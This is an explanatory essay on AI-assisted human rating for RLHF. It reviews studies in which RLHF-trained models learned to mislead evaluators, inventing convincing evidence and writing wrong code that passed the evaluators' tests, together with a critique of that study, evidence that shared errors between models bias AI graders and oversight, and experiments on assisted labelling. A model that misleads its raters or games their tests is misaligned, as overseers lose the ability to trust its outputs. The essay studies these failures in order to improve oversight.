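The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the models after training as before, so carelessness does not explain the change. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

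Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up produced much of this effect. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

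Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full story, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, the trained model learned to do little more than guess, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

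The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. In a reply included in that version, the original team says that many developers have to shorten texts and that real raters have no time to check long ones. The team cites earlier debate experiments as precedents, but the raters in those experiments at least had verified quotations from the story.

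The dispute weakens the 2024 study as evidence about ordinary training, but it also suggests that an assistant should find the relevant passage for raters. Training rewarded accuracy once the missing text was restored, and finding the passage could give raters similar access to the evidence. If the assistant only argued for an answer, raters would be left judging how the argument sounds. Neither experiment tested this extrapolation from reward models to people.

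### When the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model

An assistant may also favour some models over others. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and the assistant recognises all of the first model's mistakes but shares all of the second's. Assisted raters approve 90% of right answers, 10% of the wrong answers that the assistant recognises, and 60% of those it accepts. They therefore approve

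$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 74\%$$

of the first model's answers and

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 84\%$$

of the second's. A published comparison would show a ten-point lead for a model that is no more accurate.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

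Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, all the models that give the true answer seem to make the same error, and this would happen more often with more accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

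More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For two models that are 80% accurate on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or about 65%. If they agree on 75% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. A $\kappa$ of zero would mean they agree no more often than expected by chance. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

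Goel and colleagues had nine AI raters judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors.

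Similarity between models also seems to matter when one is trained on the other's labels. In 12 pairs of models, the trained model improved more on tasks where its errors differed from those of the model that supplied the labels. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say showing a causal effect would require a way to make models less similar without making them less capable.

Consulting several models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may be because the vote counted weak models as much as strong ones. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but with 15 models some of those answers may have been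 lucky guesses.

These studies tested AI systems without human raters. A person who reads an assistant's notes may catch some of the errors the assistant shares with the judged model, so the bias in assisted ratings may be smaller. Still, a similar pattern has appeared in practice. OpenAI's code reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in code from its own underlying model than in code written by people. Choosing an assistant from another company is sensible but not sufficient. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of grader and graded model against known answers, and a developer could do the same for each pair of assistant and judged model.

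### A reward model built with assisted ratings

The most encouraging evidence comes from a large preference dataset described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It began as 40 million pairs of responses from public collections, many with unreliable labels. People at the Chinese company Skywork AI checked a small part of the data. For each pair, they saw a language model's notes on the type of task, the qualities a good response should have, and how to judge it. They could also use search engines and AI assistants but could not leave the decision to an AI.

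Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team repeated this eight times, focusing on the kinds of pairs its current reward model got wrong, and then filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically. The eight reward models trained on this data had at most 8 billion parameters, yet the best one outperformed all the open reward models in the comparison, including models with 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. The team also reversed the labels of the pairs it had discarded and added them to the training data. This raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels had been wrong.

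A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of assistance. The same people labelled three different sets of pairs, each with a different amount of help, and the team trained a reward model on each set:

| Labels added to the starting data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| From people who saw only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| From people who also saw the AI-written notes | 72.1 |
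| From people who also used search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

The sets themselves could differ in quality. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on each set and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gain from the AI-written notes is barely larger than that, but the 2.8-point difference between the second and last rows is harder to explain by set quality.

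That larger gain cannot be credited to AI assistance alone. The last group had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI system run code to check whether it worked. They also followed a stricter procedure and may have spent more time on each pair. If they labelled this set last, practice may have helped too. The experiment supports using the tools and rules together, but doesn't show how much an AI assistant adds to a search engine and a code runner.

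In a related experiment, labels from language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checking improved it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues count people who use AI tools as human annotators, so the comparison shows what people with such tools add over AI labels alone, not what unaided people would add.

Benchmark scores for reward models also have limits as evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that higher scores on one popular benchmark do not reliably lead to better results elsewhere. A reward model can also score well and still contain an error that a language model later exploits.

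### Raters who use chatbots without saying so

Raters may also use AI assistance that the developer did not provide. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an older task in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarised research abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

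*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimates that language model use was about 30% on another summarisation task, where workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced use by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another.

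These estimates date from the first year after ChatGPT's release and are a poor guide to current use, since chatbots have become much better and more common. They also come from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. A rater who only clicks "accurate" or "inaccurate" saves less effort by asking a chatbot but is harder to catch, because there is no text to classify and hardly any typing to record.

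One possible check is to include questions with known answers that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose unaided raters would choose the chatbot's wrong answer 25% of the time. On ten such questions, an unaided rater would choose it two or three times on average, and would have only about a 0.04% chance of choosing it eight or more times. Models often make the same mistakes, so this check could sometimes catch raters who use a chatbot the developer didn't test. But the calculation assumes that the rater's errors are independent, and someone with a misconception that affects several of the questions could fail without using a chatbot. A suspicious score therefore justifies questioning the rater but doesn't justify withholding pay.

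Undeclared use also distorts experiments on assistance. Suppose 30% of the supposedly unaided raters in the invented example secretly use the same assistant as the assisted group. The unaided group's accuracy would be 76.5% instead of 75%, and the assistant's measured benefit would be 3.5 points instead of 5. On the items the assistant gets wrong, the measured harm would fall from 35 points to 24.5. A developer would underestimate both the help and the over-reliance, and could no longer use the unaided ratings as an independent check.

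### Training the same model on both kinds of rating

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on assisted ratings and once on unassisted ones. McAleese and colleagues called this the ideal way to evaluate critiques but considered it too expensive. They assumed instead that raters who catch more bugs produce data that trains a better model. Liu and colleagues' smaller experiment tests part of that assumption by measuring how different labels affect the reward model's benchmark scores.

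Programming would suit a full experiment, because hidden tests can show whether a program works without relying on raters. The developer would randomly assign raters to work with or without the assistant, give both groups the same programs and the same total budget, and train identical copies of a model on the two sets of ratings. A third copy, trained on the assistant's own ratings, would show whether the human raters had added anything. The developer would also need to repeat each training run several times, since results can vary by chance.

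If the model trained on assisted ratings passed more hidden tests than the other two, the assumption would hold for that task. If assisted raters approved more and more of its programs but the programs passed no more tests, the model would probably have learned to exploit errors that the raters shared with the assistant. Unaided raters should therefore also judge a sample of the final programs.

For a small model, the ratings would probably cost more than the computing. Each of Chandna and colleagues' longer training runs needed eight graphics processors for about three days. OpenAI's raters took a median of fifty minutes to write a critique without help, and at that pace 5,000 critiques would take more than 4,000 hours. A small model might also not learn to exploit weaknesses in the ratings that a more capable one would. Testing the models at several stages of training would at least show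 whether the gap between approval and correctness was growing.
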